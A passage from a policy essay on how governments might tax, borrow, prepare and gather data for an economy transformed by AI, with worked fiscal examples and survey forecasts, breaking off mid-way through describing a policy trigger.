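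Korinek told Sablik that everyone should become fluent in AI, and he planned to help teach a course at his children's primary school. That is sensible, although specific skills with today's tools may soon be outdated. He also warns that schools may be training the equivalent of spinners and weavers at the start of the Industrial Revolution. He and his wife want their children to grow up "as happy humans and good citizens first". For public policy, this means giving more weight to the benefits of education other than pay, such as being able to judge a political argument or enjoy a book.

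The two aims affect the budget differently. At a 30% tax rate, a degree that raises pay by $25,000 brings the government $7,500 a year, so public spending on universities partly pays for itself. In the extreme scenario that revenue disappears, but studying also costs less because students give up little pay. A fully automated society might reasonably choose more education than we have today, but it would have to treat it as a public service rather than an investment that earns back its cost in taxes.

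### Why expected growth raises interest rates

Interest rates determine which of these investments are worth borrowing for, and AI could push them up before it raises output much. People who expect to be far richer in ten years have less reason to save now, so borrowers have to offer them more. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, start from a standard formula:

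r = ρ + g / σ,

where r is the interest rate after inflation, ρ is how strongly people prefer to spend now, g is the growth of consumption, and σ is how willing people are to shift spending between years. With ρ at 1% and σ at 1, growth of 1% goes with an interest rate of 2%, and growth of 30% with a rate of 31%.

Growth forecasts and bond yields from many countries suggest a weaker link. When expected growth is one percentage point higher, interest rates are about half a point higher on average. Expected growth explains no more than about a tenth of the changes in rates, and none of the data come from an economy where people expected growth of 30%. The link could also break if AI kept inventing new things to buy, because people might then value extra money in the future as much as they do now and go on saving.

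Higher rates wouldn't necessarily mean that investors expected a boom, because people who feared that AI would kill everyone would also stop saving. Low rates don't prove that a boom is unlikely, either. Chow and colleagues first made the argument when 30- to 50-year rates were low, and concluded that either transformative AI was a long way off or the markets were wrong.

In *Transformative AI*, his June keynote at the Bank of England, Korinek (2026) described two opposing forces on the natural rate of interest, the rate at which the economy runs at full capacity with stable inflation. Companies that borrow to build data centres push it up, while workers who fear for their jobs push it down by saving more. A central bank that raised rates to cool the data centre boom would also hurt shops whose customers were already spending less. If the government supports those customers directly, as Korinek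 recommends, the central bank can set rates for the economy as a whole.

Very fast growth doesn't guarantee that a country will outgrow its debt, because interest rates could be even higher. Korinek expects the natural rate of interest under AGI to equal the value of what a machine produces in a year, minus the value it loses to wear, as a share of its cost. In the fully automated economy he modelled with Suh, that rate would be 40%, while output would grow by 18% a year. If a government paid 40% interest on debt equal to 100% of GDP, the debt would reach 119% of GDP after one year, even with a balanced budget before interest.

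Central banks would also need different indicators. They now treat high unemployment as a sign that demand is too weak. Korinek (2025), in *The Economics of Transformative AI*, suggests that under AGI unemployment may matter less and capacity use may matter more. If machines did most of the work, idle robots and data centres would be a better sign of weak demand than idle people. Even before machines do most of the work, AI could change how prices respond to shocks while the usual measures of spare capacity stay the same, according to Lenzu (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and monetary policy*.

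### Borrowing against growth that may not come

If a government balances its budget before interest, its debt changes relative to GDP as follows:

new debt ratio = old debt ratio × (1 + interest rate) / (1 + growth rate).

Suppose a country has debt at 100% of GDP, roughly the level of US federal debt. If it pays 6% interest and its GDP grows 10%, the ratio falls to about 96% after a year (100 × 1.06 / 1.10). If GDP grows only 4%, the ratio rises to about 102%. A 6% rate is plausible for a country that expects 10% growth, if interest rates rise by half a point for each point of growth.

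| Debt as a share of GDP, starting at 100% | 10% growth | 4% growth |
|---|---|---|
| After one year, budget balanced before interest | 96% | 102% |
| After ten years, budget balanced before interest | 69% | 121% |
| After ten years, deficit of 3% of GDP before interest | 95% | 154% |

A government that borrowed an extra 3% of GDP each year for grids, schools and computers would expect its debt to shrink slightly, but if growth were lower than expected, its debt would grow by half.

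Interest rates on new bonds would probably fall once investors stopped expecting a boom, but the government would keep paying 6% on the long-term bonds it had already sold. Short-term bonds reduce this risk, but the government's interest costs would jump if rates rose. Bonds that pay more when GDP grows faster would tie payments to the government's ability to make them. Few countries have issued such bonds, and investors would want extra interest for the uncertainty.

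Conversely, a country that sold long-term bonds at 3% before anyone expected a boom would gain a lot from one. Once lenders expect the boom, they demand higher interest rates, so governments that borrowed earlier get much of the benefit.

Even if growth reached 10% with interest at 6%, the country could run a deficit before interest of only about 3.6% of GDP without raising its debt ratio. Replacing cognitive workers' lost income in the extreme scenario would take 9% of GDP, so most of the money would still have to come from taxes.

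Higher interest rates also change which projects are worth borrowing for. A benefit of $100 that arrives in 40 years is worth $31 today at 3% interest but less than $10 at 6%. Higher rates therefore favour investments that pay off soon, or that would be useful without an AI boom. A transmission line, for example, could supply factories and electric cars if the data centres were never built. A supercomputer will be out of date within a few years, so a government should pay for it from current taxes rather than with 30-year bonds.

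## Acting when capital and AI companies are abroad

A government repays its debts from taxes, and it can't easily tax AI profits that arise in another country. The United States hosts most of the leading AI companies, so it risks driving them away if it raises taxes. Britain buys much of its AI from American companies. If that AI replaces British office workers, Britain loses the tax on their wages and most of the profit goes to California.

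### One subscription across a border

Suppose someone in London pays £24 a month for an American AI service. The price includes £4 of value-added tax (VAT), and the company makes a profit of £5 on the remaining £20. It pays US tax on that profit and distributes the rest as a dividend to a shareholder in Germany.

| Tax on | Taxable amount | Who collects | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| The sale | £20.00 | Britain | £4.00 |
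| The profit | £5.00 | United States | £1.05 |
| The dividend | £3.95 | United States, then Germany | £0.59, then £0.45 |

Britain gets no share of the profit because countries usually tax a foreign company's profit only if it has a physical presence there, as EconoFact's *The US – EU Dispute Over Digital Services Taxes* explains.

Suppose a British business replaces a clerk, who costs it £40,000 a year including £12,000 in taxes, with American AI. The business would normally reclaim the VAT on the AI service, so Britain would collect tax only on what the business sold and earned.

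| | AI costs £10,000 | AI costs £38,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Tax lost on the clerk's job | £12,000 | £12,000 |
| Employer's saving | £30,000 | £2,000 |
| British tax on the saving, at 25% | £7,500 | £500 |
| Net loss to the British government | £4,500 | £11,500 |

Britain's loss therefore depends heavily on how much the AI company can charge. Most of the gain stays in Britain as higher profits or lower prices if AI is cheap, but nearly all of it goes abroad if AI is expensive.

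### What an importing country can tax

*Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (Wossnig, 2026) models a case in which a foreign company supplies the AI and charges well above its cost. The company's British operation pays the difference to its parent as a licence fee, which it deducts from its taxable profit. These fees come to about 13% of national output a year, and the foreign owner uses them to buy British assets.

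| Policy | Revenue, % of output | Share of capital that foreigners end up owning |
|---|---|---|
| No new tax | 0.0 | 69% |
| 15% tax on income from robots | 1.5 | 64% |
| 10% levy on AI revenue | 3.7 | 51% |
| 30% tax on the licence fees, paid out to residents | 4.0 | 40% |

Ordinary corporate tax raises almost nothing, because the fee is deductible and competition removes the other profits. The company can't avoid the levy by moving its servers abroad, since the levy depends on sales in Britain. But when Wossnig lets the company shift profit on paper by booking its fees in a low-tax country, revenue from all the taxes together falls from 7.6% to 5.3% of output.

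The ranking is more believable than the amounts. The size of the licence fee is an assumption, and a 10% levy raises 3.7% of output only if AI revenue is about 37% of output. In the main version, foreigners can spend the fees they receive only on British assets, which exaggerates how much they end up owning. Tax treaties would also prevent many countries from taxing licence fees at 30%.

Domestic inequality statistics could miss income that flows abroad. In Wossnig's simulation, wealth inequality inside the country is lower when foreigners own the AI, because the richest winners live elsewhere. Growiec and colleagues similarly find that inequality within a country is the same whether foreigners or autonomous AI systems receive the income. A finance ministry would also need to track payments abroad.

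### When the companies are at home

A host country can tax data centres, companies or shareholders. A company can't easily move a data centre, but it can build the next one abroad. It can also book profits in another country without moving anything. Its shareholders would have to move abroad to avoid the tax, and Americans would also have to give up their citizenship, because the United States taxes its citizens wherever they live. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that companies are most likely to shop for a better jurisdiction when faced with corporate income tax or taxes on domestic AI infrastructure.

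This favours taxing shareholders. Wossnig cites an estimate that each percentage point of wealth tax reduces the number of very rich residents by about 2%. A country with a 2% tax would lose about 4% of them, which is a drawback but not a mass departure. If the response stayed proportional, a 20% tax would drive out about 40%, though no country has tested a rate near that.

Competition between governments can still push taxes down. Suppose two countries each host AI capital that earns $10 billion a year and tax those earnings at 30%, so each collects $3 billion. If one cuts its rate to 20% and attracts all the capital, it collects $4 billion and the other collects nothing. The second country then has to match the cut, and each ends up with $2 billion.

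### A global tax on capital

Trammell and Patel expect this competition to get much worse under full automation. They conclude that a global, highly progressive tax on capital or capital income would then be essentially the only way to prevent extreme inequality.

Trammell and Patel give three reasons why capital would move more easily. The first is that investors would have more new money to invest each year. Suppose an investor has equal amounts of capital in two countries and puts all new money into one after the other raises its tax. If capital earns 5% a year, the low-tax country will have twice as much of the investor's capital as the other after about eight years. If it earns 100%, that takes about seven months. Capital can also move faster if it wears out quickly. Trammell and Patel cite an estimate that AI chips lose 30% of their value a year. At that rate, an investor who replaced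 chips only in the low-tax country would reach the same two-to-one split in one year, even with a 5% return. This part of their argument already applies to data centres.

The other two reasons depend on more advanced robots. Factories could go anywhere once they no longer needed skilled workers nearby, and some might operate in international waters or in space.

Tax havens would also be harder to punish. A haven with few people has a small economy today, so larger countries can threaten it without losing much themselves. In 2010 the United States passed the Foreign Account Tax Compliance Act (FATCA), which imposed a 30% tax on US payments to foreign banks that didn't report their American customers. Switzerland gave up its banking secrecy. But if machines did all the work, the country that attracted the most capital might outgrow all the others combined and could threaten anyone who tried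 to punish it. Trammell and Patel's one hope, which they call tenuous, is that AI might help governments monitor each other and make credible promises.

They consider several other taxes and rules:

- A flat consumption tax, shared out equally, wouldn't discourage saving, but ownership of capital would go on concentrating. A progressive one has another problem, because rich people could delay their spending until a friendlier government cut the rate.
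- An inheritance tax should discourage saving less than a yearly tax on capital. About half of what people leave is money they would have spent if they had lived as long as they planned. The tax would raise little if people lived much longer, though.
- A tax on land and minerals can't drive them abroad, but they earn too little for it to limit inequality on its own.
- A minimum spending rule, like the one for American charitable foundations, would stop the biggest savers from pulling ahead.
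- Easier access to fast-growing private companies would let small investors earn the same returns as large ones.

Trammell and Patel accept that a capital tax would slow growth more than it does now. If capital earned 40% a year and owners reinvested half of that, the capital stock would grow by 20% a year. A 30% tax on that income would reduce growth to 14% if the recipients of the revenue spent it all. After 20 years, the capital stock would be just over a third of the size it would have reached without the tax.

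### Replies on enforcement and rivalry

Most of the argument about mobility concerns taxes on capital where it is located. Trammell and Patel themselves say people care much more about where they live than where their capital is. That is a good reason to tax owners where they live, on everything they own worldwide. John Q (2015) made a similar reply to Piketty in *Do we need a global tax to stop rising inequality?* He proposed higher national income taxes on the very rich and an end to lower rates on capital income, citing work by Piketty and Saez that supports top rates of 70% or more. Such taxes could achieve a lot in the United States but wouldn't help a country with few AI shareholders.

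Taxing owners at home requires other countries to report what those owners hold abroad. In an exchange in *The New York Review of Books*, Sunstein called the US law FATCA a significant step, while Christensen and Henry argued that the United States gives other countries very little information in return, which helps it remain a tax haven. Both points can be right, since a powerful country can force others to share information and may still not share its own.

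Rivalry between states makes a global agreement harder still, because AI capital could bring military power as well as revenue. *Getting Real about Taxes* treats havens as part of this rivalry and argues for containing them without first agreeing on an ideal system, which seems more practical. A group of large countries could tax companies that sell to their residents, wherever the companies put their machines. This pressure would fail only if a haven became rich enough not to need those customers.

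*Global Justice Report* (Chancel, Dietrich and colleagues, 2026) sets out a detailed plan for a global wealth tax, though it addresses inequality and climate change rather than AI. The tax starts at ten times average world wealth and reaches 20% a year for billionaires. A $10 billion fortune earning 6% a year would halve in just over four years. If capital earned 40%, as in Korinek and Suh's fully automated economy, the same fortune would grow by 12% a year as long as its owner spent nothing.

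Even some campaigners against tax havens don't think such a tax could work. Tax Research UK's *Why I oppose unworkable wealth taxes* (2026) is by a co-creator of the Tax Justice Network who helped persuade governments to make multinationals report their profits country by country. According to the United Nations, Piketty, who helped coordinate the plan, concedes that it faces major political obstacles but points to the extraordinary taxes governments imposed after the Second World War.

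### The 15% minimum tax

The nearest measure now in force is a 15% minimum tax on the profits of large multinationals, which the OECD coordinates. If an AI company books $1 billion of profit in a country that taxes it at 5%, that country can collect the remaining 10%, or $100 million, itself. If it doesn't, the parent company's home country can. If neither does, other countries where the group operates can.

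Since the start of 2026, American companies have been exempt from the second and third steps, as EY's *OECD releases 'side-by-side' arrangement exempting US multinationals* (2026) reports. The OECD justified the exemption by pointing to America's own minimum tax rules. The exemption followed a US threat to impose a "revenge tax" on countries whose taxes it considered unfair, according to Accounting Times. The first step still applies because the exemption preserves domestic minimum taxes, according to Mondaq's *OECD Inclusive Framework Reaches Agreement on Pillar Two Side-by-Side Package*.

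Even the original rules would have done little for Britain in the subscription example. A minimum tax reduces the gain from moving profits to a haven, but it doesn't give a country a share of the profits just because its residents are the customers.

### Taxing sales where the customers are

Digital services taxes give the customers' country some revenue, because they apply to sales and don't require a physical presence. Britain charges 2%, France 3% and Austria 5%, according to the Tax Foundation. Most would probably not cover AI subscriptions unless governments rewrote them. They also raise little money. Britain's brought in £700 million in 2024, or about 0.02% of GDP.

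American shareholders may pay less of these taxes than European governments expect. EconoFact describes a website that can serve extra users at no cost. If Facebook already charges the price that brings in the most advertising revenue, a 2% tax gives it no reason to change that price, so the company bears the whole tax. But every answer from an AI model uses computing power. If an AI company raises its price, it loses some customers but saves the cost of serving them, so it would probably pass part of the tax on to its customers.

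The United States has persuaded several countries to give up digital services taxes. Canada abandoned its tax after a tariff threat and India dropped its tax on digital advertising, according to Bloomberg Government's *It's Time to Abandon Digital Services Taxes for a Superior System* (2026). In June 2026 President Trump threatened a 100% tariff on all goods from any country that imposed such a tax on American companies. Xinhua's *Trump vows 100-pct tariff on countries imposing digital services tax* (2026) adds that the Supreme Court had struck down his country-by-country tariffs in February, and that their replacement could last only 150 days, so he may struggle to carry out the threat. But a country that collects $1 billion from the tax and sells $60 billion of goods to the United States still has good reason not to risk the tariff.

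Another option is to divide a company's worldwide profit between countries according to its sales in each. Suppose an AI company has revenue of $50 billion, including $2 billion from British households. If it makes $10 billion in profit, Britain's share would be $400 million.

| British revenue from | Company makes $10bn | Company makes a loss |
|---|---|---|
| 20% VAT | $400m | $400m |
| 2% digital services tax | $40m | $40m |
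| 25% tax on Britain's share of the profit | $100m | $0 |

VAT raises the most and is the safest choice. It applies to British and foreign sellers alike, so it is harder to call discriminatory. Indonesia and other countries have extended VAT to digital services, according to EY. British customers would pay most of the tax, however, so VAT can replace lost revenue from taxing wages but would not recover much of the foreign company's profit.

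Dividing profits among countries would recover some of it, but governments haven't agreed on how to do it. Under an OECD proposal called Pillar One, the largest multinationals would pay some of their profit taxes where their customers are. The negotiations have stalled, and so has a truce under which five European countries would have dropped their digital taxes once Pillar One took effect. The United Nations is negotiating a broader tax convention, with a separate agreement on cross-border services, and aims to finish in 2027. The fifth round of talks ended in August 2026, according to Tax Justice Network's *Fifth Session Summary Report* (2026). The United States left the talks in February 2025, so even a successful treaty might not bind the country with the most AI profits to share.

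### Poorer countries

On average, the poorest countries have grown faster than the richest for about 75 years, because they could import machines and know-how and use their cheap labour more productively. Korinek and Stiglitz pointed out in 2021 that machines able to replace labour would stop poor countries from catching up this way, as Trammell and Patel recount.

Suppose the labour to sew a shirt costs $5 in a rich country and $0.50 in a poor one, and shipping costs another $0.50. Clothing companies build their factories in the poor country and save $4 a shirt. If a robot could sew the shirt anywhere for $0.60, they would build near their customers instead. Under full automation, average incomes would stay roughly in proportion to the capital each country started with.

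AI would threaten call centres and outsourced programming sooner than clothing factories, because it can do that work without robots. A few countries could still catch up by selling energy or minerals, and American companies are already building data centres in the Gulf for its energy. But natural resources earn too small a share of the world's income for this to help many countries, and foreigners own about half of South Africa's natural resources.

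Poorer countries may gain the most from AI. A chatbot that gives good medical advice could transform a rural clinic that has only a nurse, but would add little in a city full of doctors. The same applies to teaching, farming advice and law. Tools that spread expertise can lower the pay of existing experts, but this would affect fewer people in a country with few experts.

Both arguments could be right, because they concern different parts of the economy. Better advice makes people healthier and more productive, but it doesn't earn the foreign currency a country needs to buy medicine or chips. A correct diagnosis also helps less if the clinic has no drugs. Cheap expertise could well matter more while robots remain expensive, but the loss of factory work could outweigh it if they become cheap.

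Access to cheap AI is probably worth more to these countries than a tax on it. In Wossnig's simulation, free open-weight models and other competition can shrink the foreign company's licence fees towards zero. The government then has no fees to tax, but the country no longer pays them.

### Sharing the gains between countries

The American ownership proposals would do nothing for people elsewhere, and a windfall clause might never pay out.

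Chancel and colleagues would use their global taxes to build a World Sovereign Fund worth about 60% of world GDP, or roughly $72 trillion at today's GDP. Every person would have an equal political voice in the fund. A 4% payout shared equally would give everyone about $350 a year, which would mean far more in the poorest regions than in the richest, where average incomes are about 16 times as high. At present, money flows from poorer countries to rich ones, which earn more on their foreign assets than they pay on their foreign debts. They estimate that this costs poorer countries about twice what they receive in development aid.

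No international body appears to have adopted a scheme for sharing AI profits between countries. A rich importing country could act alone by buying shares in AI companies and chipmakers through a public fund like Norway's. It wouldn't need a treaty or risk a tariff. Most poor countries can't afford this.

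## Deciding how much to commit before the evidence is clear

A new tax or public fund takes years to set up, so a government that wants one ready by 2030 has to start while the data still fit both a modest scenario and an extreme one. Doing nothing is also a decision because, as Shenk points out, every budget and pension promise already contains an implicit bet on AI. A government that counts on a boom that never comes could end up in a debt crisis, while one that doesn't plan for a boom could face mass unemployment with a benefit system built for ordinary recessions.

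### Fast AI and slow institutions

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects very little time to prepare. In the group's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues forecast that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. They give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will exist before 2028. Their main evidence comes from METR, which evaluates AI models. METR estimated that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as in the past, and guessed that AI accounts for about 80% of the speed-up.

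Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to keep improving quickly, but argue in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that the speed of human and organisational change will determine how soon its effects are felt. For example, AI may find new drugs faster, but clinical trials would still take years, so they would look for ways to speed up the trials. They also want to reform institutions and make society more resilient. Narayanan and Kapoor set out an earlier version of this view in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, which compares AI to electricity and the internet.

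Both forecasts could be right. AI might be able to do all office work by 2028, and firms might still take a decade to hand it over. The disagreement is over whether very capable AI would itself remove the obstacles to adoption. Even if institutions adapt slowly, a finance ministry has reason to prepare early, because its own tax office is also slow to change.

Korinek and Lockwood recommend building administrative capacity now, alongside the shift to consumption taxes, and avoiding commitments that would be hard to change. Korinek calls scenario planning the best approach to "massive uncertainty". In a 2025 seminar he used three scenarios: a productivity boost like the internet boom, AGI within 10 to 20 years, and AGI within 2 to 5 years.

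A sceptic could object that such scenarios can't guide a budget because they assume capabilities that are in doubt. Agrawal and colleagues, who asked economists to "suspend disbelief" and assume transformative AI, defend the exercise by arguing that its probability isn't zero. That justifies writing the papers, but a budget office needs to know whether the probability is 1% or 40%. The usual ten-year projection, which holds labour's share of income constant, has the same weakness, because it also assumes something about what AI will be able to do.

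### What economists and AI experts expect

Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) report the most detailed survey in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*. Between October 2025 and February 2026, they questioned 69 economists, 52 AI experts from companies and think tanks, 38 "superforecasters" with a record of very accurate predictions, and 401 members of the public. Respondents first forecast how they expected the US economy to develop, then forecast it again assuming "rapid" progress, in which AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. Economists gave rapid progress a 14% chance on average.

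| Median forecast | Economists | AI experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly GDP growth, 2045–2049 | 2.5% | 3.0% | 2.5% | 2.8% |
| The same, if AI progress is rapid | 3.5% | 5.3% | 4.0% | 4.5% |
| Range from 10th to 90th percentile, if rapid | 1.0–7.0% | 2.3–9.3% | 1.0–7.0% | 2.5–7.1% |
| Adults working or seeking work in 2050, if rapid (now 62%) | 55% | 54% | 54.6% | 57.7% |

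These forecasts are far milder than those of many AI companies. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has suggested that AI could push unemployment to 10–20% within five years, while the median economist expects 6% in 2030 even if AI progress is rapid. The extreme scenario of Korinek, Jones and colleagues also looks like an outlier. It implies average growth of about 8% a year from 2025 to 2029, but the median economist sees only a 10% chance of growth above 5.5% in those years, even with rapid progress.

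The economists' main reason is that electricity, cars and personal computers took decades to raise productivity. Karger and colleagues acknowledge that the economists may also have relied too heavily on the past because the survey displayed historical data prominently. Only two of the 69 came from the survey's group of well-known economists.

Over 80% of the spread in the survey's forecasts of growth to 2030 comes from each economist's own uncertainty. About 16% comes from disagreement over what AI of a given ability would do to the economy, and only 0.3% from disagreement over how able AI will become. Some of the 16% may really be disagreement about ability, since two people could read the same description and imagine different machines. Still, a ministry would probably learn more from watching how firms use AI than from the next benchmark score.

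An earlier survey, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), also found experts more cautious than AI companies, with nearly all forecasts falling well short of company leaders' claims about imminent superintelligence. The median expert still expected major advances, and gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics by 2040. Disagreement between experts made up about half of the variation in the panel's forecasts, a much larger share than in the economists' forecasts of growth to 2030.

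Economists remain concerned despite mild forecasts. A press article quoted by Wladawsky-Berger (2026) reports that most still see little evidence of AI disrupting the job market, but worry that policymakers aren't ready if it does.

### How earlier forecasts fared

In 1930 the economist John Maynard Keynes predicted that within a century, living standards in rich countries would be four to eight times as high and people would work about 15 hours a week. Output per person has grown roughly as much as he expected, but a full-time job still takes 35 to 40 hours a week.

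In 2013 Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford University estimated that 47% of US jobs were at high risk of computerisation, perhaps within a decade or two. They put the probability of computerisation at 94% for accountants and auditors, yet ten years later the United States employed more of them than in 2013. The paper estimated what computers might become able to do, and many readers mistook that for a forecast of job losses.

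Recent AI forecasts have a similar record. Nardo (2026) reviews Daniel Kokotajlo's 2021 essay *What 2026 Looks Like* in *Forecasting alpha is running out*. The essay's technical predictions held up, but its political and cultural ones mostly didn't, and budgets depend on both.

Forecast dates are especially unstable. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) described a very fast path to superhuman AI. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of that pace, an estimate they later raised to about 75%. By April 2026, Kokotajlo's median date for AI that could replace a company's software engineers had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in three months (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*). In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) barely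 changed the forecasts. Less than three months later, they were revised substantially after a speed-up that had a probability of less than 4% even in the forecasters' most aggressive model. Tax law cannot be rewritten every quarter to follow such revisions, even when forecasters are right to make them.

Outside AI, forecasting works better than its reputation suggests. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* describes an analysis of about a million resolved questions, in which collective forecasts generally matched how often events happened but were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas. Subject expertise doesn't seem to help much. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, superforecasters and specialists did about equally well on 38 questions.

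In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) writes that AI systems now match or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions. He lists conditional questions, such as how an election result would affect the chance of a stock market crash, among the remaining challenges. A ministry mostly needs conditional forecasts, because it wants to know what would happen if it adopted a policy.

### When a precaution pays for itself

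A ministry can still act sensibly on a rough probability. Suppose that preparing costs 0.1% of GDP, about $32 billion. In the extreme scenario, it averts a loss of 5% of GDP, perhaps because displaced workers receive support in time and keep spending. In any other scenario, the money is wasted. Preparing lowers the expected cost if the probability of the extreme scenario is above 2%, since 2% of a 5% loss is 0.1% of GDP.

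The answer changes if the remedy might fail or do harm. Preparing then pays if

p × s × L > c + (1 − p) × h,

where p is the probability of the extreme scenario, s is the chance that the remedy works, L is the loss it would avert, c is its cost, and h is the harm it does if the extreme scenario never comes.

| Assumption | Preparing pays if the probability exceeds |
|---|---|
| The remedy always works and does no harm | 2% |
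| It works half the time | 4% |
| It does harm worth 0.2% of GDP in other scenarios | 5.8% |
| It works half the time and does that harm | 11% |
| Acting late would still avert 3 of the 5 points | 5% |
| The cost recurs every year for ten years | 20% |

The last two rows matter most in practice. Preparing early adds only the benefits that a late response couldn't achieve, and a programme that looks cheap for one year may run for decades.

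The economists' survey gives a rough probability to compare with these thresholds. Given rapid progress, itself put at 14%, economists saw about a 14% chance that fewer than 45% of adults would be working or seeking work by 2050. Multiplying the two gives about 2%, which only just reaches the lowest threshold. But the case for preparing is stronger than this comparison suggests, because such a collapse would probably cost far more than 5% of GDP, and a dollar is worth more to someone who has lost a salary than to an average taxpayer. The 35–65% from Lifland and colleagues would exceed every threshold, but it is a probability that AI could do the work, and the economic damage might not follow.

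A forecaster's track record can't show whether the true probability is 2% or 6%. Checking whether 2% predictions come true 2% of the time takes hundreds of them, and an economy goes through this kind of change at most once.

### Choosing without probabilities

Ministries that distrust all such numbers can use the least-regret rule instead. An option's regret in a given scenario is how much more it costs than the best option for that scenario. The ministry picks the option whose largest regret across all scenarios is smallest. The costs below are invented examples, given as percentages of GDP.

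| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 1 | 5 | 4.5 |
| Build the systems only | 0.1 | 0.5 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Start a full programme now | 2 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 2 |

Building the systems ranks first here without any estimate of probabilities. If only the modest and extreme scenarios were possible, the full programme would have a lower expected cost than building the systems only if the extreme one were more than 56% likely.

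The least-regret method has a serious flaw: its answer depends on who writes the list of scenarios. If someone adds a catastrophe in which doing nothing costs 10%, building the systems costs 5% and the full programme costs 1%, the full programme has the smallest maximum regret, even if the catastrophe is a one-in-a-million event. The method is useful for finding options that are never disastrous, but a ministry should drop scenarios that nobody considers plausible before using it.

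Both methods so far treat the decision as now or never. Suppose a full programme costs 2% of GDP and can't be undone. Suppose also that the extreme scenario has a 30% chance of happening and would cause a 5% loss, which the programme would prevent.

- Starting now costs 2% whatever happens.
- Never starting costs 1.5% on average (30% of 5%).
- Waiting a year, and then starting only if the extreme scenario has begun, costs 0.9% on average if the delay lets through a loss of 1% (30% of 2% plus 1%).

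Waiting is best because the ministry usually avoids paying for a programme it doesn't need, but it works only if the ministry can act quickly once the programme is needed. If building a payment system takes three years, and 4 of the 5 points are lost by then, a late start costs 6%, more than the full 5-point loss. Never starting is then the best option, at an average cost of 1.5%. Spending 0.1% on the system now makes the one-year response possible again and lowers the average cost to 1%. Because this small expense makes it safe to wait, it is a better argument for early preparation than any single forecast.

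Waiting is also worthless if the ministry learns nothing in the meantime. The scenarios barely diverge before 2028, so the ministry might learn very little in the first year.

### What to build first

Because waiting for clearer evidence has value, the measures best suited to early action are those that are cheap, easy to reverse and slow to build. The costs here are rough, order-of-magnitude estimates for the United States.

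| Measure | Cost | How easy to reverse | Time to build |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better data | Under 0.01% of GDP a year | Easy | One to two years |
| Payment systems | A few hundredths of 1%, mostly once | Easy, though the money is gone | One to two years |
| Tax administration | About 0.05% a year | Fairly easy | Two to five years |
| Small public fund | 0.1–0.5%, held as assets | Fairly easy, perhaps at a loss | One to two years |
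| Large transfers | 4–13% a year | Very hard | Weeks, if a payment system exists |
| New tax base | Small to run, but large for taxpayers | Hard | Two years or more, plus the politics |

The top three measures together cost about 0.1% of GDP, the same amount as in the worked case. For comparison, the Bureau of Labor Statistics spends about $700 million a year, or 0.002% of GDP, and the Internal Revenue Service spends about $12 billion.

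Payment systems deserve their high priority. In spring 2020 the US government sent its first pandemic payments by bank transfer within about three weeks of the law passing, because the tax agency already had many people's account details. People who hadn't filed a tax return often waited much longer. A register that covered everyone would close that gap, but it would also be another large government database to protect.

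A small public fund would give officials practice before they had to manage a large one. Korinek and Lockwood say that returns would "remain modest" if AI stalled, but a fund that held only AI shares could do worse.

New tax bases are the hardest policies to time, because they are slow to build and hard to undo. An official review recommended a broad consumption tax for Australia in 1975, but the country didn't pass its goods and services tax until 1999 and began collecting it a year later. One compromise is to introduce a new tax at a very low rate. When the United States introduced its modern income tax in 1913, the top rate was 7%, and by 1918 the war had pushed it to 77%. Having a small tax in place therefore lets a government raise a lot of money quickly in an emergency, but such increases are also why opponents doubt that the rate will stay low.

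Economists in Karger and colleagues' survey also tended to favour limited measures. About 72% supported retraining for displaced workers and 62% supported better unemployment insurance, but only 14% supported a job guarantee, compared with 57% of the public. Every group thought the US was unlikely to adopt any of the survey's six policies by the end of 2026. Some respondents expected a universal basic income to become inevitable if AI progressed rapidly. Congress would then probably have to design one quickly.

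### Laws that require better data

The WARN Act, a 1988 US law, generally requires companies with at least 100 workers to give 60 days' notice of a plant closure or mass layoff. In March 2025 New York State added a box to its own version of the notice form for employers to tick if automation was a cause. In the first months, none of the hundreds of employers that filed notices ticked it.

Senators Josh Hawley and Mark Warner proposed a broader federal law in November 2025. Their AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act would require large companies and federal agencies to report every quarter how many people they laid off, hired or retrained because of AI, and how many vacancies they left unfilled. Counting unfilled vacancies would be an improvement, since the clearest sign of harm so far is weak hiring of young workers. But employers would still decide whether AI was the cause, and they may prefer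 to blame AI or to hide its role.

Collecting facts that require no opinion about causes would be more useful. Most states' payroll tax records show what each worker earned but not their occupation. Adding occupation would let statisticians compare jobs that are exposed to AI with those that aren't nationwide, instead of relying on data from one payroll company's clients. A law could also require large AI providers to report how much of their customers' use is automated, by industry. Companies would complain about the paperwork and revealing business secrets, so the agency should publish only totals.

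Shenk thinks inattention is the bigger problem, because agencies already collect figures on wages, patents and AI adoption but don't use them to test which economic forecast is proving accurate. He is right that doing so would cost almost nothing. But it wouldn't settle the dispute over young workers, because the existing sources conflict sharply. Better job records would also miss some of the gains. Coyle and Poquiz, whose work Agrawal and colleagues summarise, argue that GDP leaves out much of the value of free or personalised digital services.

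### A trigger, step by step

A trigger lets legislators agree on a policy now and start it only if a measured indicator crosses a set level. Here is one possible design for a cash payment.

1. The indicator is labour's share of business output, which the Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes about five weeks after each quarter.
2. The threshold is a fall of two percentage points below the mid-2026 level.
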